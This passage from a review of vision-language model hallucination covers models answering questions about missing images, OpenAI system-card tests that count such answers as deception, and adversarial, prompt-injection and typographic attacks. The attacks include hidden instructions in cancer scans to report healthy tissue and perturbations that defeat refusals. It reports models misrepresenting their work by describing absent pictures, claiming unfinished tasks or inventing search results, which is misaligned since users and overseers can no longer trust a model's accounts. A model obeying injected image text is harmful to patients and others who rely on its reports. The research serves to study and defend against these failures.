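The prompts are the same with and without the images, and never mention that the images are missing. On MicroVQA, a test of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% correctly with them. Its mirage score is therefore 43.8 / 61.5, or about 71%.

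Four leading models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones towards the top. One of the six, MMMU-Pro, is a version of an older test, and its developers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without images.

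These percentages need some care, because the mirage score gives credit for luck. On a yes-or-no test, a model that tosses a coin without the picture and scores 80% with it has a mirage score of 62.5%, although everything it knows comes from the picture. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives a fairer figure. With five options per question, chance on MicroVQA is 20%, and GPT-5.1's score becomes:

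(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 57%

More than half of GPT-5.1's score above chance didn't require the picture. That is a weaker result than 71%, but it is still a serious problem for a test of reading microscope images.

The study states that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the further gain from adding them, but its own counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, the model answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images (32.1%), and adding the images raised its accuracy by 36.7 percentage points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical expertise, its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run with a different prompt, since Asadi and colleagues report elsewhere that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these same two tests. Either way,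 Gemini 3 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the study, seems to have depended on images more than the general claim suggests.

A result from another group, using a different model, is consistent with the main finding. Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.2 system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro with images and 42.3% without, which would give it a mirage score of 74%, or 67% after subtracting chance. This is in the same range as the Stanford results, though Lee and colleagues did not set out to repeat that experiment. Their system might also be expected to rely on text, because it learned to use images by training only a small projection.

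### The model that beat radiologists without X-rays

*Mirage* describes an experiment with ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers with the X-rays removed. They then tested it on questions the benchmark's owners keep private. It outperformed every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the average of the human radiologists by more than 10%.

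The small model can't have read any X-rays, so the questions must contain clues to their answers. A question might mention a particular device or finding that makes some answers more likely, and anyone writing wrong options for hundreds of thousands of questions will tend to write them in recognisable ways. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA and the final test set was private.

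The comparison with radiologists can mislead because they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source to learn patterns in the answers, and doing so would not have made them better doctors. The result is strong evidence that a model can score high on ReXVQA without reading an X-ray. It doesn't establish that the larger models got their scores this way, since they had the pictures and may have used them.

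As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. When they did this for three models on three benchmarks, about three quarters of the questions were removed. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA benchmark to 15.4% on the 240 questions that remained. The ranking of the models also changed on two of the three benchmarks.

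Luck accounts for some of the removed questions. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would answer correctly on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and all of those would be removed. GPT-5.1's accuracy of 15.4% on the remaining questions is below the 20% that random choice would give. This suggests that the text of these questions points to a wrong answer and that GPT-5.1 often followed the text even though it had the picture, but they may also just be the hardest questions. The researchers warn against treating the new accuracies as absolute measures.

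### Why guessing scored lower

Benchmark designers had known for years that some questions can be answered without their images. They usually looked for such questions by telling a model that the image was missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks to compare this approach with their own, which left out the image without telling the model. For the guessing version, the instructions said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess and a reason.

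GPT-5.1 had the same information about the answer in both conditions, but it scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better without that instruction in 23, worse in five and equally well in two.

The researchers suggest that when the model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. When the prompt implies that there is a picture, they think it instead produces the kind of answer that followed such questions in training, using patterns that neither it nor a human reader would state as reasons. This is plausible given how models generate text. If the model first writes a description that fits the most likely answer, the answer then follows from the description.

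The result may have a more ordinary explanation. The added instruction changed several things at once, including the request for a written reason, and models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. The comparison used only one model, and nobody examined its activations. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference. Whatever the mechanism, asking a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the picture.

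### Explanations of pictures that did not exist

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may take this as evidence of how the models reached their answers. Without an image, the models in *Mirage* described visual features that would support their answers, and rarely wrote that they were using the phrasing of the question or the frequency of a disease. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the ones the models wrote when they had real images.

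When a model cites a bright area on the left side of a brain scan that nobody supplied, researchers can be sure that its explanation is unfaithful, because the bright area cannot be the cause of its diagnosis. They can seldom be sure of this in other cases, because they don't know what caused the output.

A model that invents a picture when it has none might still use a real one when it has it, so its explanations of real pictures may not be equally false. But the two kinds of explanation would look alike, so someone who checks a model's work by reading its explanations couldn't tell which kind they were reading.

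*Mirage Probes* (2026) follows up on this question by examining the model's activations. The researchers ask the model each question twice, with and without its image, and compare the responses. If the two are sufficiently alike, they label the response given with the image "mirage-like". They then test whether a probe can recover this label from the activations. A reliable probe could help developers by flagging an answer that ignores the image, even when the answer and its explanation look fine.

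The label is only a proxy, as *Mirage Probes* acknowledges. A model shown a photograph of yellow bananas will call them yellow, and it may well give the same answer with no photograph, but the first answer could still have come from the picture. A photograph of red bananas would show whether the model used the picture, because the correct answer would differ from the expected one. CounterCount applies this principle with pictures of four-eared rabbits.

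### OpenAI's missing-image tests

OpenAI had found the same behaviour before the Stanford study and was already training against it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on safety tests of the model, describes a test that removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave answers classified as deceptive in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

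OpenAI put this test in the card's section on deception rather than the one on hallucination, which covers factual errors in text. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Answering a question about a chart implies having looked at it, so an answer about a missing chart misrepresents what the model did. The same section covers models that claim to have finished coding tasks they hadn't, and models that make up search results when the search tool is broken.

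The card also suggests that training could produce this behavior, because models rewarded for success may learn to be overconfident or to trick imperfect graders. In the mirage tests, a grader that checked only the final letter of a multiple-choice answer would have rewarded 44% of GPT-5.1's answers to MicroVQA without images, but would have given no reward for a reply that the image was missing. OpenAI changed this incentive for GPT-5 by giving it tasks with essential content removed, including questions about absent images, and rewarding it for saying that it could not do them.

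"Deception" is a strong word for some of these cases. If a model's written reasoning also describes the missing chart, its answer doesn't misrepresent that reasoning, and the whole process is mistaken from the start. That is closer to what Asadi and colleagues mean by a mirage. "Deception" better describes the effect on the user, who comes away with a false belief about where the answer came from. In either case, the concern is whether people can supervise a model, which is separate from whether an outsider can attack it.

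The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, splits the test by how strictly the question specifies the form of the answer.

| Reasoning model | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that some questions included instructions such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following them over declining to answer. This accounts for the gap between 88.8% and 54%, but not for the 20-point rise where the format was lenient. Between the same two models, the deception rate also rose on a set of impossible coding tasks, from 17.6% to 25.6%, even though the company's estimate for real ChatGPT conversations fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

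Outside of testing, software also usually requires a model to answer in a strict format. A program that screens marketplace listings, for example, needs the answer "genuine" or "counterfeit" and cannot use a paragraph about a failed upload. In such systems, no human reads the answer before the program acts on it. A seller who noticed that listings with broken image files were being approved could exploit the flaw without an adversarial perturbation. None of these tests examined such a scheme, but a developer could prevent it with a simple check that the image has arrived before the program calls the model.

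The 9% for GPT-5 is far below the Stanford average of over 60%, although GPT-5 was among the models tested there. Differences between the tests probably contribute to the gap. OpenAI asked about scientific charts and had trained the model on missing inputs, whereas the Stanford questions ranged from paintings to skin lesions. OpenAI counted responses that a classifier marked as deceptive, while the Stanford judge counted every response that lacked a caveat. The two OpenAI system cards also describe their measures differently. The first reports the share of deceptive responses, and the second reports whether the model attempts an answer. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 may therefore be partly due to a change in the measure, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 can be compared directly.

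### Newer models

Most published missing-image rates are for models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports deception on a sample of typical conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) lists no test with missing images in its table of contents, and its forecast of disallowed content in ChatGPT covers only text-only conversations.

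OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has two tests in its section on deceiving users. One covers coding, and the other gives the model a task that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable, then counts how often the final message does not mention the missing tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A missing search tool and a missing picture are similar problems, so GPT-6 Astra may well handle missing pictures better too. But results on the two problems do not always change together. GPT-5.2's rate with broken browsing tools was almost the same as GPT-5.1's (9.1% against 9.4%), while its missing-image rate rose sharply.

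Anthropic runs a related test of what it calls "input hallucination". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test uses 500 prompts in which an attachment is missing or a placeholder was never filled in. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 91.8% of the time. Their failure rates of 6 to 8% are far below those in *Mirage*, which tested older Claude models. But the missing attachments can be contracts or spreadsheets as well as photographs, so the failure rate for images alone could be much higher.

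The Stanford test uses 200 short questions and no pictures, so anyone with access to a model can run it in an afternoon. Until someone publishes results for the models now in use, the high rates of early 2026 are good evidence that the problem was widespread across companies, but weak evidence of how common it is today.

### Whether anyone acts on the answer

All of these tests end when the model has answered. Whether a false answer does any harm depends on what happens next, which can be written as another product:

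expected harm = p(false answer) × p(someone acts on it, given that it is false) × cost of acting on it

CHAIR, POPE and the missing-image tests estimate the first term only for questions that researchers chose. They don't involve users, so they can't estimate the second term. They also count all errors equally, so an invented toaster lowers a model's score as much as an invented traffic light.

The second term could be high or low for the same error. A person who forgot to attach a photograph may realise it when the model describes a painting they have never seen. Someone who asks about a mole and believes they sent the photograph has no such clue. If the answer is "melanoma", they will probably see a doctor, who will look at the actual mole. If the answer is that the mole is harmless, they may do nothing. A test that counts each answer as one mirage can't distinguish an error that a doctor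 will probably correct from one that may never be checked.

Measuring this would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers could give doctors or sellers a set of real decisions, show a model's answers to half of them, include some cases where the image failed to upload, and compare the two groups' decisions. They would also need to test automated systems. Asadi and colleagues worry most about an image that goes missing inside a chain of programs, because the next program would receive a confident description and could not detect that there was no image behind it.

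## Experiments in which an attacker causes the hallucination

In some experiments, researchers act as attackers and alter a picture to try to make a model misdescribe it, whereas nobody tried to mislead the models in CHAIR, POPE or the missing-image tests. The effects of these attacks range from almost complete control of the model's answer to no more than the effect of random noise.

### What the attacker knows and controls

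A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Li and colleagues use three standard levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. For VLMs, this often means having the image encoder but not the language model, because many developers reuse public encoders.

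An attacker can realistically get white-box access to open models, which anyone can download, but not to closed ones such as GPT-5 or Claude. To attack a closed model, researchers usually prepare the picture on open models and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one.

Most of these studies let the attacker change the picture but not the model or the user's question. This is more plausible when the attacker supplies the picture. A seller of counterfeit shoes, for example, uploads their own photographs and can alter them freely. But to mislead a blind user about a stove, an attacker would have to intercept the user's photograph between the phone and the model, and could perhaps replace the model's answer instead.

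### What a limit of 4/255 allows

Researchers limit the size of an adversarial perturbation so that a person looking at the picture would be unlikely to notice it. A digital picture usually stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 to 255. A limit of 4/255 means:

|new value − old value| ≤ 4, for every colour value of every pixel

The limit is written as a fraction because software often rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. If a pixel in the gas flame has a blue value of 230, the attacker can set that value anywhere from 226 to 234, a change of at most 1.6% of the full range. They can do this to every pixel at once.

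Random changes of this size mostly cancel out, because a neuron adds up many inputs and some rise while others fall. An attacker who knows the weights can choose changes that all push the sum in the same direction. In LLaVA-1.5, a patch is 14 pixels wide and contains 588 colour values. If a neuron gave them all weights of equal size, coordinated changes would shift its sum 588 times as far as a single change would, while random ones would typically shift it about √588, or 24, times as far. Real weights are unequal and later layers complicate the calculation, but this is the basic reason a change too small to notice can have a large effect.

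### Choosing the answer in advance

*Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes VMA, a method that adjusts a picture to raise the probability that the model assigns to each token of a false answer chosen in advance. The researchers had full access to the four open models they attacked.

For their hallucination test, they chose an object in each of 518 POPE images and asked the model whether it was there, so the right answer was always yes. The table gives the share of images for which the model said the object was absent.

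| Model | Original images | Altered images (4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.34% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.69% | 100% |
| Phi3 | 6.69% | 99.83% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.86% | 98.97% |

These percentages correspond to 583 cases rather than 518, so one of the study's figures is probably wrong, but the effect is far too large for that to matter. More importantly, POPE is mainly known for detecting when models report absent objects, and this attack produced the opposite error. Denying a visible object is still a false statement about the image, and when the object is a lit stove, it is more dangerous than reporting one that isn't there.

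A model's error rate on the original images did not predict its vulnerability. Of the four models, LLaVA denied the fewest objects in those images but every object in the altered ones, so a test on ordinary photographs would have ranked it as the safest.

VMA can also make a model produce whole sentences that have nothing to do with the picture. Across 500 combinations of question, picture and target sentence, it succeeded about 90% of the time on average, though longer outputs were harder to control. The same method can get past refusals. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Phi3 complied with 0.58% of requests when the picture was unaltered and 99.81% when it was altered at 4/255. An altered picture can therefore cause either harmful errors or harmful compliance, without one leading to the other.

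VMA's main weakness, which its developers acknowledge, is that pictures made for one model rarely work on another. The near-perfect success rates apply to an attacker who has the exact model in use.

### Encouraging errors the model already makes

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, which is unrelated to the Stanford study with a similar title, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make models hallucinate more without choosing which false statements they would make. They used a pattern in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Sometimes one token, often a comma or another token with little meaning, receives a very large share of the attention from the tokens after it, and is called an attention sink. In the descriptions they studied, the text after a sink tended to be less closely related to the picture.

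They suspect that the pattern comes from training examples in which an answer first describes the picture and then drifts into general remarks. Their attack alters the picture so that more sinks form. They asked models for detailed descriptions and had GPT-4 judge each sentence against human annotations. For comparison, they added random noise of the same strength. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of hallucinated sentences.

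| Model | Original share | Attack, 2/255 | Noise, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | +2.0 | −2.6 | +3.9 | −2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | +0.6 | −2.3 | +5.5 | −2.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | +3.3 | +5.2 | +6.5 | +0.6 |
| Shikra | 53.0% | +3.1 | +3.1 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

At 2/255, random noise increased hallucination more than the attack did on MiniGPT-4 and about as much on Shikra, so those two results are weak evidence that the attack worked. At 8/255, the attack increased hallucination more than noise did on all four models, but the increases were still modest. On another measure, the share of hallucinated words, LLaVA-1.5's score fell by 3.5 points under the weakest attack, which means it hallucinated less.

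The attack transferred between models just as unevenly. When the researchers prepared pictures on one open model and tried them on another, the change in hallucinated sentences ranged from -0.2 to +10.9 points. On two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share of hallucinated words rose by 3.4 and 5.3 points respectively.

These effects are much smaller than VMA's, probably because VMA optimises the picture for the one answer that the test checks, while the attention attack only encourages a pattern that tends to come before errors. The models targeted by the attention attack were also already getting more than half their sentences wrong.

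*Mirage in the Eyes* also tested its attack on models running methods designed to reduce hallucination, including OPERA, which penalises attention sinks. OPERA lowered MiniGPT-4's share of hallucinated sentences from 58.1% to 43.7% on ordinary pictures, but the attack at 5/255 raised it to 60.8%. A method that works well on ordinary pictures can therefore give little protection when somebody alters them.

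### Replacing what the model sees

A model forced to say "no" to one question may still describe the rest of the picture correctly. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, set a stricter standard. They took pairs of pictures, such as a dog and a cat, and altered the first so that the language model received tokens resembling those of the second at every position. They counted the replacement as complete only if, in separate conversations, the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that there was a cat, and denied that there was a dog.

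In tests on 469 pairs of pictures, attacks with full access to Qwen3-VL achieved complete replacement, where the model reported the new object and no longer reported the old one, in 8.7% of pairs at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 64.4% at 8/255. At 4/255, the model confirmed the new object in 80.6% of pairs, but in many of these it also still reported the old one. Results for Qwen2.5-VL were similar, with complete replacement in 33.0% of pairs at 4/255.

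The researchers compared this with an attack that, like VMA, optimises the picture for a particular answer. Its rate of complete replacement levelled off at about 24%, even when they raised the limit from 4/255 to 16/255. The attack often got the model to name the new object but did poorly at getting it to deny the old one. The VMA result of nearly 100% may therefore be weak evidence of how the same models would have answered other questions about those pictures.

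Attacking video required even smaller changes. At 1/255, where each colour value can change by at most one step, the attack completely replaced the content of 35.9% of 128 videos. This result assumes that the attacker knows which frames the model will sample and that nobody compresses the video again before the model receives it.

When the replacement was incomplete, the model often merged the two sources into one plausible scene, which the researchers call semantic fusion. In one example, they altered a clip from an old film to resemble a video of someone peeling potatoes. The model described a person peeling something with a knife, but its description also included the outdoor setting and the woman from the film. When asked to name the main object, it output "banana", which was in neither video.

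Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar did not test whether their pictures work on other models or survive compression. They left out both requirements so they could measure the smallest change that can replace a picture's content, and they describe the result as a measure of robustness rather than a deployable attack. The method did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within the number of steps they allowed. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored all the answers, and they did not check its scores against human judgement.

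### Models the attacker cannot inspect

Attacks on closed models usually need larger changes. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) allowed changes of up to 16/255, four times the limit in the VMA table. They used five open models to alter each picture, aiming to mislead all five, and then asked commercial models to describe it in at most 25 words.

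| Model (tested August 2026) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

These numbers look better for the attacker than the 38.2% for complete replacement, but the standard for success was looser. GPT-4o scored how similar the model's description of the altered picture was to its description of the picture the attacker wanted it to see. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success, so a description that mentioned both the old and new objects could pass.

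Ordinary image processing removed only part of the effect. On 100 pairs of pictures and six slightly older commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The best of the six defences, a program trained to clean up altered images, lowered it to 58.7%. Photo-sharing sites and messaging apps often compress pictures, and the attack would still work in many cases after that compression.

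Other teams report similar results. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% for Claude 4.6 and 76.5% for Claude 4.7. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These selected examples don't give a success rate, but they show that the attack can work on the products people use as well as through programming interfaces.

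Newer models show some signs of resisting these attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 models were somewhat harder to mislead than GPT-5.5 (69.6%), but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%). It is also hard to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Two older attacks that Jia and colleagues ran for comparison succeeded less than 1% of the time on commercial models, and a developer who had tested only those would have concluded that the models were safe.

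### Cancer images with hidden instructions

An attacker who can't calculate a perturbation can write an instruction on the image instead. In a prompt injection attack, an adversary hides an instruction in the material that a model processes, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included liver scans, melanoma photographs and microscope slides. The hidden instruction was to report that the organ looked healthy.

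The researchers ran 594 attacks, placing the instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. A physician judged whether each answer missed the cancer.

| Model | Missed without the instruction | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

This attack could injure people more directly than any other in this section. If a doctor or patient believed a false report that a tumour was healthy tissue, treatment could start months late. The attacker needs access only to the image or prompt before it reaches the model, not to the model itself. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs, and may send them on to an outside AI company.

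The study does not show that patients would be harmed, because no doctor used the answers. Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of cancers that the researchers had chosen for being highly suspicious, so a hospital would have had good reason not to rely on them. The sample of eighteen images was also small, and the developers have since replaced all four models.

A person might notice an instruction they can read, so the researchers also tried tiny writing and dark grey letters on black. GPT-4o and Reka Core were about as vulnerable to these as to obvious writing. With the low-contrast letters, Claude 3 Opus's miss rate dropped from 69% to 14% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 58% to 33%, perhaps because the Claude models often could not read the writing.

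Reminding the models to behave ethically lowered the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not help the other three models. Asking a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer for malicious content did not reliably help.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) later tested models on 100 video clips of operations and endoscopies instead of still images. When false text stayed on screen throughout the clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Text shown in only part of the clip usually reduced accuracy less.

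The oncology study could only test for missed disease because every image showed cancer. The surgical study also tested for false alarms, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. Text claiming there was no bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 100% to 77%. Text claiming there was bleeding lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%.

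Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The attack made these assessments less accurate too, especially for flow and quantity. The researchers conclude that the injected text disrupts the model's perception rather than only overriding its final decision, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Asadi and colleagues found that models readily describe visual details to support an answer even when given no image, so a model that has accepted "no bleeding" from the text could write matching observations even if its perception hadn't changed.

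### Cars, robot arms and physical scenes

A false description could do physical harm if a machine acts on it. *ADVEDM* (2025) tests this with VLMs that make decisions for self-driving cars and robot arms. The researchers assume a grey-box attacker who has the system's image encoder but not its language model, and who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range.

Earlier attacks tended to disrupt the model's view of the entire scene. A robot told to pick up one of two objects would then report that neither was on the table and do nothing. *ADVEDM* removes a single object, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light, from the model's view or adds one to it, and leaves the rest of the scene intact. An attack succeeds if the system makes the decision that would be right if the object were really absent or present.

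On 100 road scenes from each of two collections, attacks that removed an object succeeded 74.5% and 80.8% of the time, averaged over four models. Attacks that added one succeeded 71.5% and 76.3% of the time. Earlier methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. On 100 pictures of objects on a desk, the rates were 68.8% for removal and 64.5% for addition. The researchers also connected the models to a real robot arm, whose movements followed the models' errors about what was on the desk.

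No car moved in the driving tests, and a complete vehicle might have other sensors that detect the pedestrian. The researchers altered the pictures digitally after the camera had taken them. An attacker would therefore need to alter the camera's data, and someone with that access might be able to interfere with the car more directly.

A physical attack avoids this problem because the attacker only has to put something in front of the camera. It is also more difficult, since lighting, distance and angle change how the object looks. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes adding a specially designed object to a robot's surroundings to make the robot fail to grasp something. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker places a natural-looking patch in the robot's view to steer the robot towards a chosen movement.

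These attacks often assume more access or control than a real attacker would probably have. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) notes that the first systematic study of these robots relied on full access to the model and control of a simulation. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) makes a similar criticism and shows that an attacker who observes only the beginning of a robot's movement can still disrupt it.

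The robots in these four studies run vision-language-action models, which output movements instead of text. A visual hallucination as defined here requires a statement about an image, so a robot reaching for the wrong place does not count as one. The robot may have failed to recognise the object, or recognised it and moved badly. *ADVEDM* is more relevant to the link between hallucination and physical harm, even though its pictures are digital, because its models output text describing what they have detected before they select an action.

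### Whether an induced error is a hallucination

A false description that an attacker induces is a hallucination by definition, because the original scene does not support it. The cause makes no difference to the person relying on the answer, but induced hallucinations may have little in common, in their causes, with those that occur without an attack.

When Veikherman and colleagues examined spontaneous errors, they usually found the right answer somewhere in the model's representation of the picture. The attack by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar changes that representation. If the language model receives tokens that closely resemble those of a cat, "cat" is a sensible description of its input, so the language model is not hallucinating when it gives that answer.

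Prompt injection seems different from the other attacks. Some models in the oncology study replied that they had ignored the disease "as instructed". Clusmann and colleagues counted these answers as harmless because they revealed the attack, but the answers suggest that a model can detect a tumour and still follow an injected instruction to report healthy tissue. That behaviour is closer to harmful compliance than to a failure of vision.

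The attention attack most plausibly exploits ordinary hallucination, since it strengthens a pattern that also precedes errors on unaltered images, but it had the weakest effects. There is therefore strong evidence that an attacker can make VLMs state false things about images, but much less evidence that such attacks work because the models tend to hallucinate. This partly supports Li and colleagues' view that hallucination is mainly a reliability issue.

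The distinction affects which remedy would work. Training a model to rely less on its language prior might stop it from calling red bananas yellow, but would not obviously help if an attacker has made the encoder's output resemble yellow bananas. Researchers could tell the two problems apart by running Veikherman and colleagues' probe on attacked pictures. If the probe still detected the original object, the language model would be failing to use information it received, as it does in many spontaneous errors. If the probe detected only the attacker's object, the fault would be in the encoder or the projection.

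## Explaining what neurons do, and how explanations fail

A probe can detect whether a model's activations still contain information about the original object after an attack, but it doesn't identify the neurons that use this information. Researchers look for those neurons by describing what each one responds to and then testing the descriptions. If developers knew what every neuron did, they could look for weaknesses before an attacker found them. Researchers disagree about how close anyone is to knowing this, and the disagreement intensified in the autumn of 2026.

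### One neuron, from examples to ablation

The language model inside LLaVA-1.5 has 352,256 neurons (32 layers of 11,008 each), far too many for people to examine by hand. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) automated most of the work in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. One of their examples is a neuron that responds to lamps.

To find the inputs that activate each neuron most, they first ran the model on about 23,000 captioned photographs, recorded each neuron's activation at every image patch and text token, and kept the 50 examples with the highest values. In one photograph, the lamp neuron was active mainly at the patches that contain a desk lamp.

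GPT-4o then received some of the top examples and proposed the description "concept related to lamps". A mask covered each photograph and was more transparent where the activation was higher, so the lamp showed through and the rest of the room was dim.

The next step was to test whether the description predicts activations. A separate program that outlines any object named in words, Grounded SAM 2, received the description and a photograph but not the activations. It predicted 1 for patches inside the outline of a lamp and 0 for all others. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations:

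score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activation at patch i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the real and predicted activations rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means the description does not help predict the neuron's activation.

A made-up example shows how an incomplete description can still score high. Suppose a picture has ten patches and a lamp fills two of them, where the neuron's activations are 9 and 7. If the activation is 0 everywhere else, the description "lamps" scores 0.99. If the neuron also has an activation of 4 at a patch of sunlit window, "lamps" still scores 0.92, even though it doesn't cover the window.

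A good score also leaves open whether the neuron affects the answer, which is why the last step is ablation. A researcher would set the lamp neuron's activation to zero, ask the model about the same photograph and measure the change:

effect = log p("lamp" | neuron on) − log p("lamp" | neuron off)

The effect should be larger than the effect on unrelated words such as "chair" and larger than that of switching off a random neuron. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the neuron may not contribute to this answer, or other neurons may carry the same information and make up for its loss.

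The choice of pictures limits what the explanations can capture. Xu and colleagues used everyday photographs from LLaVA's own training data, and the 50 top examples are about 0.2% of them. If a neuron responded most strongly to tumours on scans, GPT-4o would be shown no scans and would describe the neuron by whichever household object activated it most.

### CLIP and the written label

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of such neurons and was published before chatbots could accept pictures. It examined CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. LLaVA's image encoder is a later version of CLIP, with a different architecture from the one the study examined most closely.

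They found neurons that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One responds to a photograph of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and a picture of the written word "spider". They sampled 50 neurons from the last layer of this kind and judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several different recognisable things, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6%. With such a small sample, the true share of interpretable neurons in the layer could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

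They tested one neuron much more thoroughly, the Donald Trump neuron, which appeared in every version of CLIP they examined. They labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. At the highest activations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower activations, they found associates such as Mike Pence. Photographs of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags drove the activation strongly negative, which a description based only on the top examples would have left out.

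If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, someone can activate it by writing the name. In a typographic attack, a written label overrides the object in the picture. With the word "iPod" overlaid eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

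The attack often worked with photographs of handwritten notes too, so it requires, in OpenAI's words, "no more technology than pen and paper". Unlike making an adversarial perturbation, it requires neither the model's weights nor an optimisation procedure.

According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, first noticed that the model was reading text in pictures and proposed the attack on that basis, so the weakness was not discovered by studying neurons alone. Studying them did provide a likely reason why the attack works: later stages receive much the same activation from the word as from the thing. It also suggested variants, such as the dollar signs, that nobody would think of from the label alone. This is one of the clearest cases in which explaining neurons was useful for security, though the explanation was at least as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

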